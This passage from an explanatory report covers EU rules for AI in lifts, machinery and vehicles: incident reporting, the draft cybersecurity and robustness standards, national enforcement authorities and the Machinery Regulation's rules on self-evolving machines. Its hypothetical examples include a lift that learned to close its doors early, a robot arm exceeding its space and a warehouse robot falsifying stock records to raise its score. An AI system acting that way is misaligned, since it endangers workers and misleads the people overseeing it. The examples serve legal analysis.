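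If the intruder had instead broken into the company's update server and used it to send out malicious code, the company would report a severe incident under the CRA, with the same first two deadlines but a final report due a month after the second. Under the Omnibus, providers of some AI systems built on their own general-purpose models send the Article 73 report to the AI Office instead of national authorities. This change does not affect the lift, because the AI Office's new role excludes AI in products covered by Annex I.

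An accident involving the lift that learned to close its doors early, without any intruder, would require only one of these reports. Article 73 would still apply, since a serious incident does not require an attacker. The CRA duty most likely would not apply, since nobody exploited a vulnerability and nothing compromised the product's security. ENISA and the CSIRT might never learn of the accident, even if other companies use the same model.

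If the doors closed early but the passenger pulled her arm out in time, there would be no serious incident to report under the AI Act either. The CRA is stricter about near misses and covers some incidents that could have done damage, but only damage to security. The company would still have to inform the market surveillance authority under Article 20 of the AI Act if it realised that its lifts presented a risk. To realise this, it would have to notice a pattern of early closings that might look like normal door operation.

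Article 73 currently applies to very few systems because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, although it did not postpone Article 73 itself. The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to connected products already on the market.

### How a committee turns Article 15 into tests

The lift company needs harmonised standards to turn a phrase like "as resilient as possible" into tests it can run. Before the AI Act became law, the European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) set out a plan for European standards bodies to do the technical preparation for it. The final request, M/593, went to two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023.

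CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), whose members come from national standards bodies. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but the committee divided them between two working groups. Working Group 4 received the Commission's items on accuracy and robustness, along with logging, transparency and human oversight, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. Working Group 5 is responsible for cybersecurity.

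The cybersecurity standard is much further along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, drafted by Working Group 5, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. The catalogue entry lists enquiry as the latest stage and 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but doesn't give the result of the vote.

Under the draft, a provider first describes how and where people will use the system and what an attacker might want from it. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, and chooses measures. For each type of attack listed in Article 15(5), and for model flaws, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, the five verbs that the Article uses. Another clause covers threats to generative AI.

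The provider then has to test the measures. The tests cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and breaches of confidentiality, and testers may combine several attacks in one exercise. One clause deals with assumptions about what the attacker knows. For the lift, one test could assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate the best pattern for his coat, and another that he can only experiment in front of the doors.

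Ordinary cybersecurity is outside the scope of the draft, so it would not help the company secure its maintenance server. A different committee, JTC 13, is writing standards for that for the CRA. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN, CENELEC and ETSI Work Programme* (2025) gave 30 August 2026 as the adoption deadline for the first of these, on general principles. A company that uses the shortcut in the CRA will probably still want both sets of standards, one to secure the server and one to show that it has dealt with attacks on the model.

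The definition of a model flaw in prEN 18282 affects whether the draft standard covers misalignment. It defines a flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system's security, reliability or intended behaviour. According to the accompanying notes, flaws can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" and exist independently of external attacks. The notes would cover the impatient lift, but the definition covers it only if somebody exploits its behaviour. The narrower reading, which requires exploitation, is more plausible because the draft is about resilience to third parties.

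Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), addresses the overlap from the safety side. It defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft on logging, reproduces its note that threats and vulnerabilities to an AI system count as hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. Theft of the lift's model would therefore be a cybersecurity risk but probably not a hazard, whereas secretly changing the model could be both. The cybersecurity draft, by contrast, has a note that describes risk in terms of harm to an organisation, so engineers in the two groups can use the same word for harm to different parties.

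The logging draft may prove more useful than the other two for telling attacks from misalignment. Its examples of events a system may record include changes in performance, security status and data integrity. An authority should be able to use the logs to check that the system in operation conformed to the version the provider placed on the market. The logs could show that somebody had changed the settings of the hacked lift, whereas for the impatient lift they would show the original model doing what it had learned to do.

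### Why the robustness standard is late

The history of the robustness standard is more confusing because the draft that originally covered robustness, prEN 18229-2, now covers transparency. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* gives the draft's subject as accuracy and robustness, and a comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* calls prEN 18229-2 a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for part 2, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its summary is entirely about transparency.

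Robustness seems to have moved to a new part 5. DIN's entries for part 5 and for part 4, on accuracy, both give 4 August 2026 as the project start date, and neither lists a draft. The standards bodies' catalogues gave the following status for the main documents.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry 7 May 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project began 4 August 2026 |
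| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency; formerly accuracy and robustness | In draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Enquiry from October 2025 to January 2026 |

The cybersecurity project began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN, and took 18 months to reach enquiry. At the same pace, the robustness draft would reach that stage in February 2028, after the duties for Annex III systems start to apply. Working Group 4 may well be faster because it can reuse material from the old part 2.

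Even the drafts that have reached enquiry are behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, less than six months after the cybersecurity project started. The catalogue's target date for enquiry was August 2025 for prEN 18282 and February 2025 for the logging draft. The committee missed the February target by more than 15 months. The Act's text kept changing until 2024, so experts began work before it was final. They also had to agree on how to assess risks to fundamental rights, which few product standards had covered before.

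In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up work on the standards, partly by letting drafts that do well at the enquiry stage skip the usual second vote. The Omnibus has since eased some of the pressure by giving the committee more time, although the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) did not expect it to affect the committee's work significantly.

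The delay could mean that some makers have to pay a notified body for an assessment they could otherwise do themselves. Some product laws let companies skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. For products that contain high-risk AI, the amended AI Act allows this only if the company also follows harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. A finished cybersecurity standard would not be enough without one for robustness.

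### Disputes over ISO standards and industry influence

Part of the delay comes from disagreement about how much to borrow from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Companies that sell worldwide generally prefer international standards because they can then design a product once. However, many ISO standards on management and security help an organisation deal with risks to itself, while the AI Act is meant to protect other people from its products.

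ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had decided to write its own standards on risk management and trustworthiness, rather than develop them jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee also started European projects on quality management and conformity assessment. Smith (2025), in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, called the resulting quality management draft "home-grown".

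The committee still borrows from international standards where it can. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, on logging, is an international draft that JTC 21 adopted, and the European logging draft adds requirements specific to the AI Act. Working Group 5 took many of its definitions of attacks from ISO documents. This seems a sensible compromise, since data poisoning works the same way everywhere, while how much risk the public should bear is partly a political question.

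That political element is also why critics object to industry's influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, but the experts who draft the text often work for companies with a stake in the result. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the committee's members. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part, but they have far fewer people to send to meetings.

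Counting the committee's members does not show what they changed. The cybersecurity draft leaves providers considerable freedom. A provider that finds a technique not "reasonably attainable" may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Industry experts may have wanted that clause, but Article 15 already requires only solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Elected legislators had therefore given companies much of this freedom before the committee started work.

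## Which national authorities enforce the AI Act

Standards can turn "as resilient as possible" into tests, but national market surveillance authorities will judge whether a system on sale is good enough. The AI Act lets each EU country choose its own authorities. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Germany chose its telecoms regulator. Latvia's lead authority is a consumer protection office.

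### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the AI Act required every member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. The notifying authority approves and monitors the notified bodies that test AI systems before sale. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) points out that the Act says very little about this role.

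The authorities must be independent and impartial, and governments must give them enough money, staff and equipment. The staff need to understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. Hardly any existing agency has all of this expertise, so almost any agency a government chooses will have to hire or borrow staff.

Other parts of the Act limit this choice. AI in a regulated product, such as a lift, normally stays with the authority that already supervises the product, and financial supervisors normally oversee the AI that banks use to provide financial services. For high-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections, a country must choose its data protection authority or a body that meets the same independence conditions. Governments can therefore choose freely mainly for the other sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment,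 education and critical infrastructure.

Countries also had to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and all 27 have done so. These bodies can demand a high-risk system's documentation and ask the market surveillance authority to test the system.

### How many countries have chosen

Most EU member states missed the deadline for naming their authorities. A week before it, Pinto found that 13 of the 27 had not announced any and 21 had not sent their parliaments a bill. French agencies reportedly spent months negotiating who would do what, while an early election delayed Germany.

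By 17 June 2026, nine countries had named both types of authority, according to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had neither. Germany has since completed its law, which would bring the number of countries with both to ten.

The latest count, from November 2026, is second-hand. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying a Politico report, said 16 countries were late. Six had not chosen an authority and ten had made only provisional decisions, which would leave 11 countries with final decisions.

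The total is plausible, but some details are doubtful. The six include Hungary, where the Future of Life Institute found a 2025 decree that gave the job to a government minister. They exclude Estonia, which had named nobody by June. In ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, Estonia's digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the decisions could come early in the next parliament's term. Denmark's status is also unclear. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had no national supervisor, although a Danish law had named three authorities a year earlier.

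Counts also differ because a country can announce an authority, pass a law and notify the European Commission at different times. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that in March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight countries. The Commission marked three of these as awaiting a final national decision.

The gaps already matter because some of the Act's rules are in force. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives February 2025 as the start date for the bans and August 2026 for the transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. In a country without an authority, nobody is responsible for enforcing those rules against most companies. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against late governments, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked it to. Pakosta would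 prefer a central EU authority to handle enforcement.

### What kinds of agency governments picked

The table shows the lead authority in 13 countries. The entries for Germany and Italy reflect the laws now in force, and the others describe the position in June 2026.

| Type of agency | Country | Lead authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | In law |
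| Telecommunications | Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | In law |
| | Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Designated |
| | Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Designated; also the notifying authority |
| | Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services | In law, alongside other authorities |
| Consumer protection | Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Contact point; a ministry report suggests 12 to 14 authorities in all |
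| | France | Consumer and competition directorate (DGCCRF) | Proposed, alongside many others |
| Data protection | Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Bill introduced in December 2024 |
| | Netherlands | Data protection authority, jointly with the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Draft law of April 2026 |
| New body | Spain | AI supervisory agency (AESIA) | Set up in 2023; other parts of the law still in draft |
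| | Poland | Commission on Development and Safety of AI | Passed by the lower house |
| Sector regulators | Ireland | 15 existing bodies | In law; a central AI office planned |
| | Finland | Existing market surveillance authorities | In law since January 2026 |

The categories overlap because a country's lead authority may handle only part of the enforcement. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities*, an April 2026 survey of 19 countries, found that most had chosen or proposed to divide enforcement among several authorities. Nine, including Ireland and Finland, gave some of the work to their telecoms regulator.

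A consumer protection agency already knows how to handle complaints, inspect products and order sellers to fix them, which is most of what the Act requires of a market surveillance authority. However, high-risk AI often harms people who did not buy it. For example, when an employer buys recruitment software, an applicant the software rejects may never learn that it exists. An agency that relies on complaints from dissatisfied buyers could easily miss such harm.

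In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together data protection authorities, recommended that they oversee many high-risk systems and serve as single points of contact. It cited their independence and their legal and technical skills. Of the 14 national plans that Pinto examined in July 2025, nine gave data protection authorities a market surveillance role, but only Luxembourg's made one the single point of contact. The best argument against giving them these roles is that the Act also covers risks unrelated to privacy, such as a blackout caused by power-grid software that processes no personal data.

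Spain and Poland chose to create new bodies. A new body can hire for AI from the start and has no older duties, but it also has to recruit all its staff, write its procedures and work out its role alongside established regulators. Pinto expected this to cause delays. All nine countries that had named both types of authority by June 2026 relied on existing bodies, which fits the prediction, but so did many of the countries that were late.

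Sector regulators know how their industries use a product. Finland's medicines agency, for instance, will understand a clinic better than a general AI office would. But each regulator needs AI specialists, who are scarce and expensive, and a company whose software serves several industries may have to explain it to several regulators. France plans to have 17 market surveillance authorities, some of which share responsibility for the same systems. Ireland has chosen to coordinate its 15 authorities through a central AI office.

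### Germany's telecoms regulator

Germany's AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG) took effect on 29 July 2026 and gives the central enforcement role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy, post and railways. PCtipp's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt die KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* lists radio equipment, personnel management, critical infrastructure and education among the areas where the agency supervises AI. The agency also enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency rules in those areas.

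Authorities that already supervise regulated products continue to do so when the products contain AI. The Bundestag's *Umsetzung von EU-Vorgaben im Bereich der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reports the bill's first debate, in which digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that companies would keep their familiar contacts. A lift maker would deal with the office that already checks its lifts, while a company that sells recruitment software would deal with the Bundesnetzagentur. A coordination centre at the agency helps the other authorities with complex decisions. The agency also takes complaints from the public and forwards those that other authorities are responsible for.

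The bill's cost estimates suggest that much of the work will happen outside the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal administration would spend about €15.9 million a year, plus a one-time €4 million, while the states, whose offices do most of Germany's product checks, would spend €33.1 million a year. Franziska Brantner of the Greens called the arrangement a patchwork that would slow things down. Robin Jünger of the far-right AfD objected to the new posts and their cost.

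A telecoms regulator is an attractive choice to enforce the AI Act because it has engineers, is used to dealing with large companies that have good lawyers, and must already be independent under EU telecoms law. Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has also been the country's main supervisor of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act since 2024.

That experience is also part of the problem, because governments keep giving the agency more to do. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported in August that the agency had become the top supervisor for both the AI Act and the Data Act that year, and would probably take on a law on political advertising next. Yet the government planned no new posts in the agency's services and platforms area, where staffing was far below the calculated need. The Left party had asked for more staff when the Bundestag first debated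 the bill.

The other main objection concerns fundamental rights. In an earlier draft of the law, the government justified leaving out the data protection authorities partly on the grounds that they "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights", which it treated as a possible barrier to innovation. Pinto reported that the authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The bill did provide for an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise certain high-risk systems, probably because the Act sets stricter conditions for policing, borders and courts.

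The agency also has to promote innovation. It will run a test environment for new AI systems and advise small companies. Its president, Klaus Müller, has described the agency as an "enabler". The AI Act calls for authorities to offer this help, but an official who has spent months helping a start-up may find it harder to fine the company later.

Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, leads enforcement rather than its cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The Bundestag's account of the bill does not mention the BSI. The BSI already advises on IT security, so the Bundesnetzagentur can presumably ask for its help, but the Bundesnetzagentur must decide whether recruitment software meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

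### Italy's cybersecurity agency

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made the cybersecurity agency ACN the main market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. Legislative Decree 179/2026, which took effect on 23 October 2026, set out the details, according to LavoriPubblici's *D.Lgs. 179/2026* (2026).

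AgID supervises the organisations that assess AI systems, while ACN supervises the systems themselves. For example, if a system that recognises faces in a stadium crowd needs an independent assessment before sale, AgID decides whether an Italian organisation is competent to do it. AgID also audits that organisation and can suspend its approval. Once the stadium is using the system, ACN investigates any problems.

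Key4biz's *AI Act, ecco i poteri e i compiti di AgID e ACN* explains that ACN can open a case on its own initiative or after a serious incident, a complaint with some substance, or a tip from another authority. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For minor breaches, the authorities can order a company to stop instead of fining it.

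ACN shares supervision with other authorities. The Bank of Italy, the markets regulator CONSOB and the insurance supervisor IVASS keep their powers over finance, and the data protection authority, the Garante, acts in the areas that the AI Act reserves for such bodies. The 2026 decree gave the Garante this role; Pinto had earlier listed Italy among five countries that excluded their data protection authority completely.

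Key4biz interprets the choice of ACN as a sign of the weight Italy gives to technical security and resilience, though this is not an official explanation. There is also a practical argument for ACN, which already enforces the NIS2 cybersecurity rules in Italy and so receives incident notifications and holds registers of many of the companies it will now supervise for AI (DLA Piper, *Diritto Intelligente*, 2026).

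This could help with incidents whose cause is unclear. In the lift example, the security report and the accident report went to separate bodies, but ACN can receive both types of report for many AI systems, such as software that manages a water network. If the software suddenly shuts off the supply, ACN can consider whether someone attacked it or whether it had learned something its developer never intended. ACN would also receive reports of serious incidents with no attacker, which a cybersecurity agency elsewhere might not.

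The law firm also warned companies that ACN can inspect them without notice. The EU's market surveillance regulation provides for unannounced inspections by any market surveillance authority, so this power has little to do with ACN being a security agency.

ACN's independence is an obvious concern because the agency works under the authority of Italy's prime minister. In Terris' *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (2026) describes the Italian system as dividing AI oversight among government agencies. Under Article 70, an authority must act independently, but it need not be as separate from the government as a data protection authority. ACN could still face an awkward conflict if it had to investigate AI that another part of the government had bought. Hungary raises a similar concern because it made a minister its market surveillance authority.

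Fundamental rights are a harder problem for a security agency. Recruitment software that consistently marks down women may be secure, and a specialist in network attacks has no particular reason to look for such bias. The special rules that involve the Garante do not cover recruitment, so the case would normally go to ACN. Italy's five fundamental rights bodies could demand the documentation and ask for tests, but they could not order the software off the market under the AI Act.

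### Whether the choice changes enforcement

There is no evidence yet that one type of agency enforces the AI Act better than another. The high-risk duties were delayed, so authorities have had little to enforce apart from the bans and the transparency rules. At the end of November 2026, DLA Piper was still predicting Italy's first published decisions.

The clearest enforcement so far has come from the European Commission, whose AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported. This was central supervision, so it can't be used to judge national authorities such as ACN or the Bundesnetzagentur.

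Staffing may matter more than the type of agency. A telecoms regulator with 50 AI specialists would probably oversee recruitment software better than a data protection authority with two. Governments must report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, which should eventually make this easier to check.

The type of agency is more likely to affect which cases an authority opens. Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, will see incident reports that suggest security failures. If Luxembourg's bill passes, its data protection commission will hear from people who think a company has misused their data. Italy could therefore investigate recruitment software for leaking CVs while Luxembourg investigates the same software for discrimination.

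EU law should limit the effect of differences between national authorities. If one authority takes measures against an AI system and nobody objects in time, the other countries have to act too. One strict authority could therefore get a dangerous system off the market across the EU, if it notices the danger and has the staff to prove it.

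## Learning machines under the EU Machinery Regulation

AI in machinery, such as warehouse robots and automated forklifts, now falls mostly outside the AI Act. The authorities that check machines will instead judge it under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation is a conventional product-safety law, with essential requirements, conformity assessment and CE marking, but the annex that contains its rules on guards and emergency stops also requires manufacturers to address the risks from hackers and from machines that learn.

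### Corruption, attacks and errors

Section 1.1.9 of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III concerns corruption, meaning unwanted changes to a machine's software, data or hardware. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". The same duty therefore applies whether a technician loads the wrong file by mistake or an intruder loads a malicious one.

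The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. After an accident, an investigator could use this evidence to check whether somebody had changed the software.

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, also combines safety and security. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable operator mistakes must not lead to hazardous situations. Where appropriate to the risks, the control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard.

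In the recitals, the European Union limited these security duties to proportionate measures that protect the machine's safety, and left other cybersecurity problems to other laws. If a thief copies a warehouse's floor plan from a robot and changes nothing, section 1.1.9 probably doesn't apply, though the Cyber Resilience Act might.

### What "self-evolving behaviour" means

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, but it does not define self-evolving behaviour. The testing company Intertek (2025) wrote that the term had caused considerable debate and covered far more than many technologists might assume.

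The extra rules are hardest to apply to a model that learned in the factory but stays fixed after sale. On a narrow reading, its behaviour does not evolve, so the rules do not apply. Recital 55 supports this reading, because it excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on third-party assessment of safety software. But the same recital describes the excluded software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and that description fits a neural network poorly.

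The EU's reasons for being strict about self-evolving systems also support a wider reading, because they include opacity and dependence on data, and a fixed neural network can have both. The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but a manufacturer that relies on it takes a risk until the Commission or a court settles the question.

### Staying within a defined task and movement space

Under section 1.2.1, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the system must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year.

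A second log, which is not limited to learning machines, records interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. It must be available for five years after each upload. Both logs exist only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

The rule on task and movement space comes close to a legal ban on misaligned behaviour, because it applies whatever causes a machine to go beyond its limits. Suppose a robot arm learns that it can work faster by reaching over a barrier into a walkway. No part has broken and nobody has attacked the arm, but its manufacturer has still failed to meet the requirement.

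However, the manufacturer defines the task and the space. An arm that may "move parcels" has more freedom than one that may only move them from a particular conveyor to a particular pallet. The arm might also learn to swing parcels past a worker's head while staying within its permitted task and area. Another part of section 1.2.1 would probably cover that, since it requires manufacturers to prevent machines from changing their own settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations.

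The requirements also apply only where a corresponding hazard exists, which the annex defines as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A warehouse robot that learns to falsify stock records to improve its performance score is misaligned, but this behaviour probably does not violate the regulation. If a requirement cannot be fully met given the state of the art, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

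A manufacturer can often comply without finding out what goal its software has learned. For example, a simple, separate controller could cut power to a robot arm whenever the arm reaches the edge of its permitted area. This would limit the effects of a wrong goal without correcting it, which may be enough for a machine bolted to the floor.

### Which systems need a third party

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines. Part A of Annex I lists the products that a notified body must assess instead. It includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It also includes machinery with such a system built in, though the notified body has to assess only that system.

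A machine doesn't need a notified body's assessment just because it learns. A robot that learns the quickest route needs no notified body for its route planning if a separate system keeps it from hitting people. If a manufacturer buys a learning safety component that a notified body has already assessed, it doesn't have to get its machine certified merely for containing that component.

Person-detection devices without self-evolving behaviour belong in Part B of the annex, along with chainsaws and circular saws. Their makers can avoid assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled, yet it can determine whether anyone outside the company examines a person-detection system before sale.

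### A warehouse robot that keeps learning

Suppose a company sells a robot that carries shelves through a warehouse where people also work. The robot uses a camera and a model to detect people, and it stops when somebody is in its way. The company developed the model itself, and the model keeps learning from footage of each customer's warehouse.

Staff can mark a stop as unnecessary, and the model learns from this too. Most unnecessary stops involve boxes on the floor. After eighteen months, the model has learned to ignore boxes but has also become worse at noticing crouching people.

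Before selling the robot, the company needs a notified body to assess the detection system. The company can have the design examined and then control its own production, have its full quality assurance system approved, or have each unit checked. An examination before sale cannot cover every state the model might later reach, so the company has to provide convincing evidence about the learning process as well as the model it ships.

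The company's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. The company intends the robot to get better at recognising local uniforms, but not to learn to ignore crouching workers. It would have a weak defence if it argued that this requirement therefore excludes the second change, because it also has a general duty to identify hazards and must prevent learned changes that could be dangerous.

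The company would have to show that learning cannot reduce detection below a safe level. It could test each update on a fixed set of images, including images of crouching workers, before the robot uses it. It could also add a laser scanner that stops the robot near any obstacle, whatever the camera detects.

The evidence goes to different people:

- The notified body gets the evidence it needs to assess the detection system before sale.
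- The market surveillance authority can ask for the technical documentation for at least ten years. It can also ask for the logs and, if it needs them to check compliance, the source code or programming logic.
- The customer gets the instructions, access to the declaration of conformity and a CE marking followed by the notified body's number. The regulation does not give the customer or an injured worker a right to the logs.

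If the robot hits a crouching worker, the authority could use the logs to check whether anyone had tampered with the software. The decision records might show how the model came to classify people as boxes. But the company has to keep those records for only a year, so it may already have deleted the ones from the first six months, when the problem began.

If the warehouse owner had retrained the model in a way the company did not foresee, the owner might have to take over the manufacturer's obligations. An owner takes them over when such a modification creates or increases a danger and makes certain new protective measures necessary. Here the model learned as the company designed it to, so the company would presumably remain responsible.

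The regulation's essential requirements apply in full, even though the company has no harmonised standard yet for proving that its robot is safe. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, reported in August that there were no such standards for AI under the regulation (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

The company and its notified body therefore have to decide for themselves how often the robot may fail to detect a person, how many situations to test, and how to show that the robot will stay within that limit after future updates. They also have to decide what counts as a record of one of the robot's decisions. A camera image and a confidence score might be enough, or the company might also need to save the model as it was at that moment. Another notified body could reasonably give different answers.

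### Why machinery left the AI Act

The AI Act was originally going to apply directly to this robot. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. AI that is high-risk under a law in Section A must meet the requirements of both the Act and the product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, which includes the laws on cars and aircraft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

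Industry mainly argued that the two laws duplicated each other. The law firm Cooley explained that makers of machines with AI safety components could have faced obligations under both. A company might have had to work out how to document risks, logs and cybersecurity for the same robot twice. This is a serious concern in a sector where about 98 per cent of companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals.

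Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, described how the other sectors were nearly exempted too. The European Parliament wanted to exempt them all, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission for industry's position. The deal negotiators reached on 7 May 2026 exempted only machinery, one of twelve sectors. Caroli thought a general exemption would have risked inconsistent rules and overloaded the bodies that write standards.

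The Omnibus requires the Commission to add the AI Act's main requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, according to the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

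The requirements could be awkward to draft because the Commission has to add them to Annex III, which covers how manufacturers design and build machines, and a deadline for reporting an accident doesn't fit naturally there. Parliament and the Council also have two months to object, and either can extend that by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would need to adopt the rules by the end of March 2028, and manufacturers would need to see them much earlier.

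The European Trade Union Confederation wrote in Social Europe that the Commission had begun work on the change, but that nobody yet knew precisely how the requirements would appear in the Machinery Regulation.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity for high-risk AI. This doesn't help the robot company much yet, because the robustness standard is still at an early stage.

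### The unions' case against the interval

ETUC argued that the move leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific protection until the new rules arrive. In its example, an AI braking system on a forklift fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure.

The AI Act's duties for products that remain in Section A, such as lifts, also start only in August 2028, so the move to Section B does not explain most of this wait. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new rules no later than those products do.

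The duties for lifts will start automatically, but those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing its work. If the Commission is late, workers around machines could have less protection than people in lifts.

Some duties for learning systems will also apply to machinery from January 2027, more than a year and a half before the AI Act's requirements apply to lifts. The table compares the duties that the Commission must transfer with those already in the Machinery Regulation.

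| AI Act duty | Existing duty under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Assess risks before sale, including foreseeable hazards from intended learning |
| Quality of training data | No specific duty |
| Logs | Keep data on a learning system's safety decisions for one year; log safety software versions for five |
| Human oversight | Provide stop controls and a way to correct learning machines; make planned actions understandable where relevant |
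| Robustness and cybersecurity | Prevent hazards from faults, errors and foreseeable attacks |
| Quality management | Keep series production compliant; a full quality system is one assessment option |
| Monitoring after sale | Test samples and record complaints where the risks justify it |
| Serious incident reports | Tell authorities immediately if a non-compliant machine presents a risk |

ETUC therefore overstates the gap for machines that keep learning, but is right that some protections are missing. Nobody has to show that the forklift's training images included enough people stepping out from behind boxes. The maker also has to alert authorities only if it has reason to believe that the forklift does not comply, so it might not have to report a near miss.

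The regulation may not require the forklift's braking system to record its decisions if the system learned only in the factory. Even if the system keeps learning, the regulation requires the records only for national authorities, not for the driver or a safety representative.

ETUC also worries that legislators could narrow the definition of "safety component" further. The current definition should still cover the forklift's brakes, because their purpose is to prevent injury. The law firm Arthur Cox reported that draft Commission guidelines use only the AI Act's definition to decide whether a system is high-risk. This helps cover built-in systems, because the Machinery Regulation uses the term only for components that companies sell separately.

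But AI in a product is high-risk only if it is also part of something that needs third-party assessment. A braking system with a fixed model might not meet that condition if its maker can assess it without a third party. The Commission has to write the new rules only for high-risk AI, so a forklift with such a braking system could remain outside them even after August 2028.

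## Approving automated vehicles for safety and cybersecurity

The AI Act treats cars much as it now treats machinery, leaving most rules for the AI inside them to vehicle law. The European authorities that grant type approval for new designs must consider what happens if a part fails, a working system misjudges the road, or someone attacks the car.

### Faults, limitations and attacks

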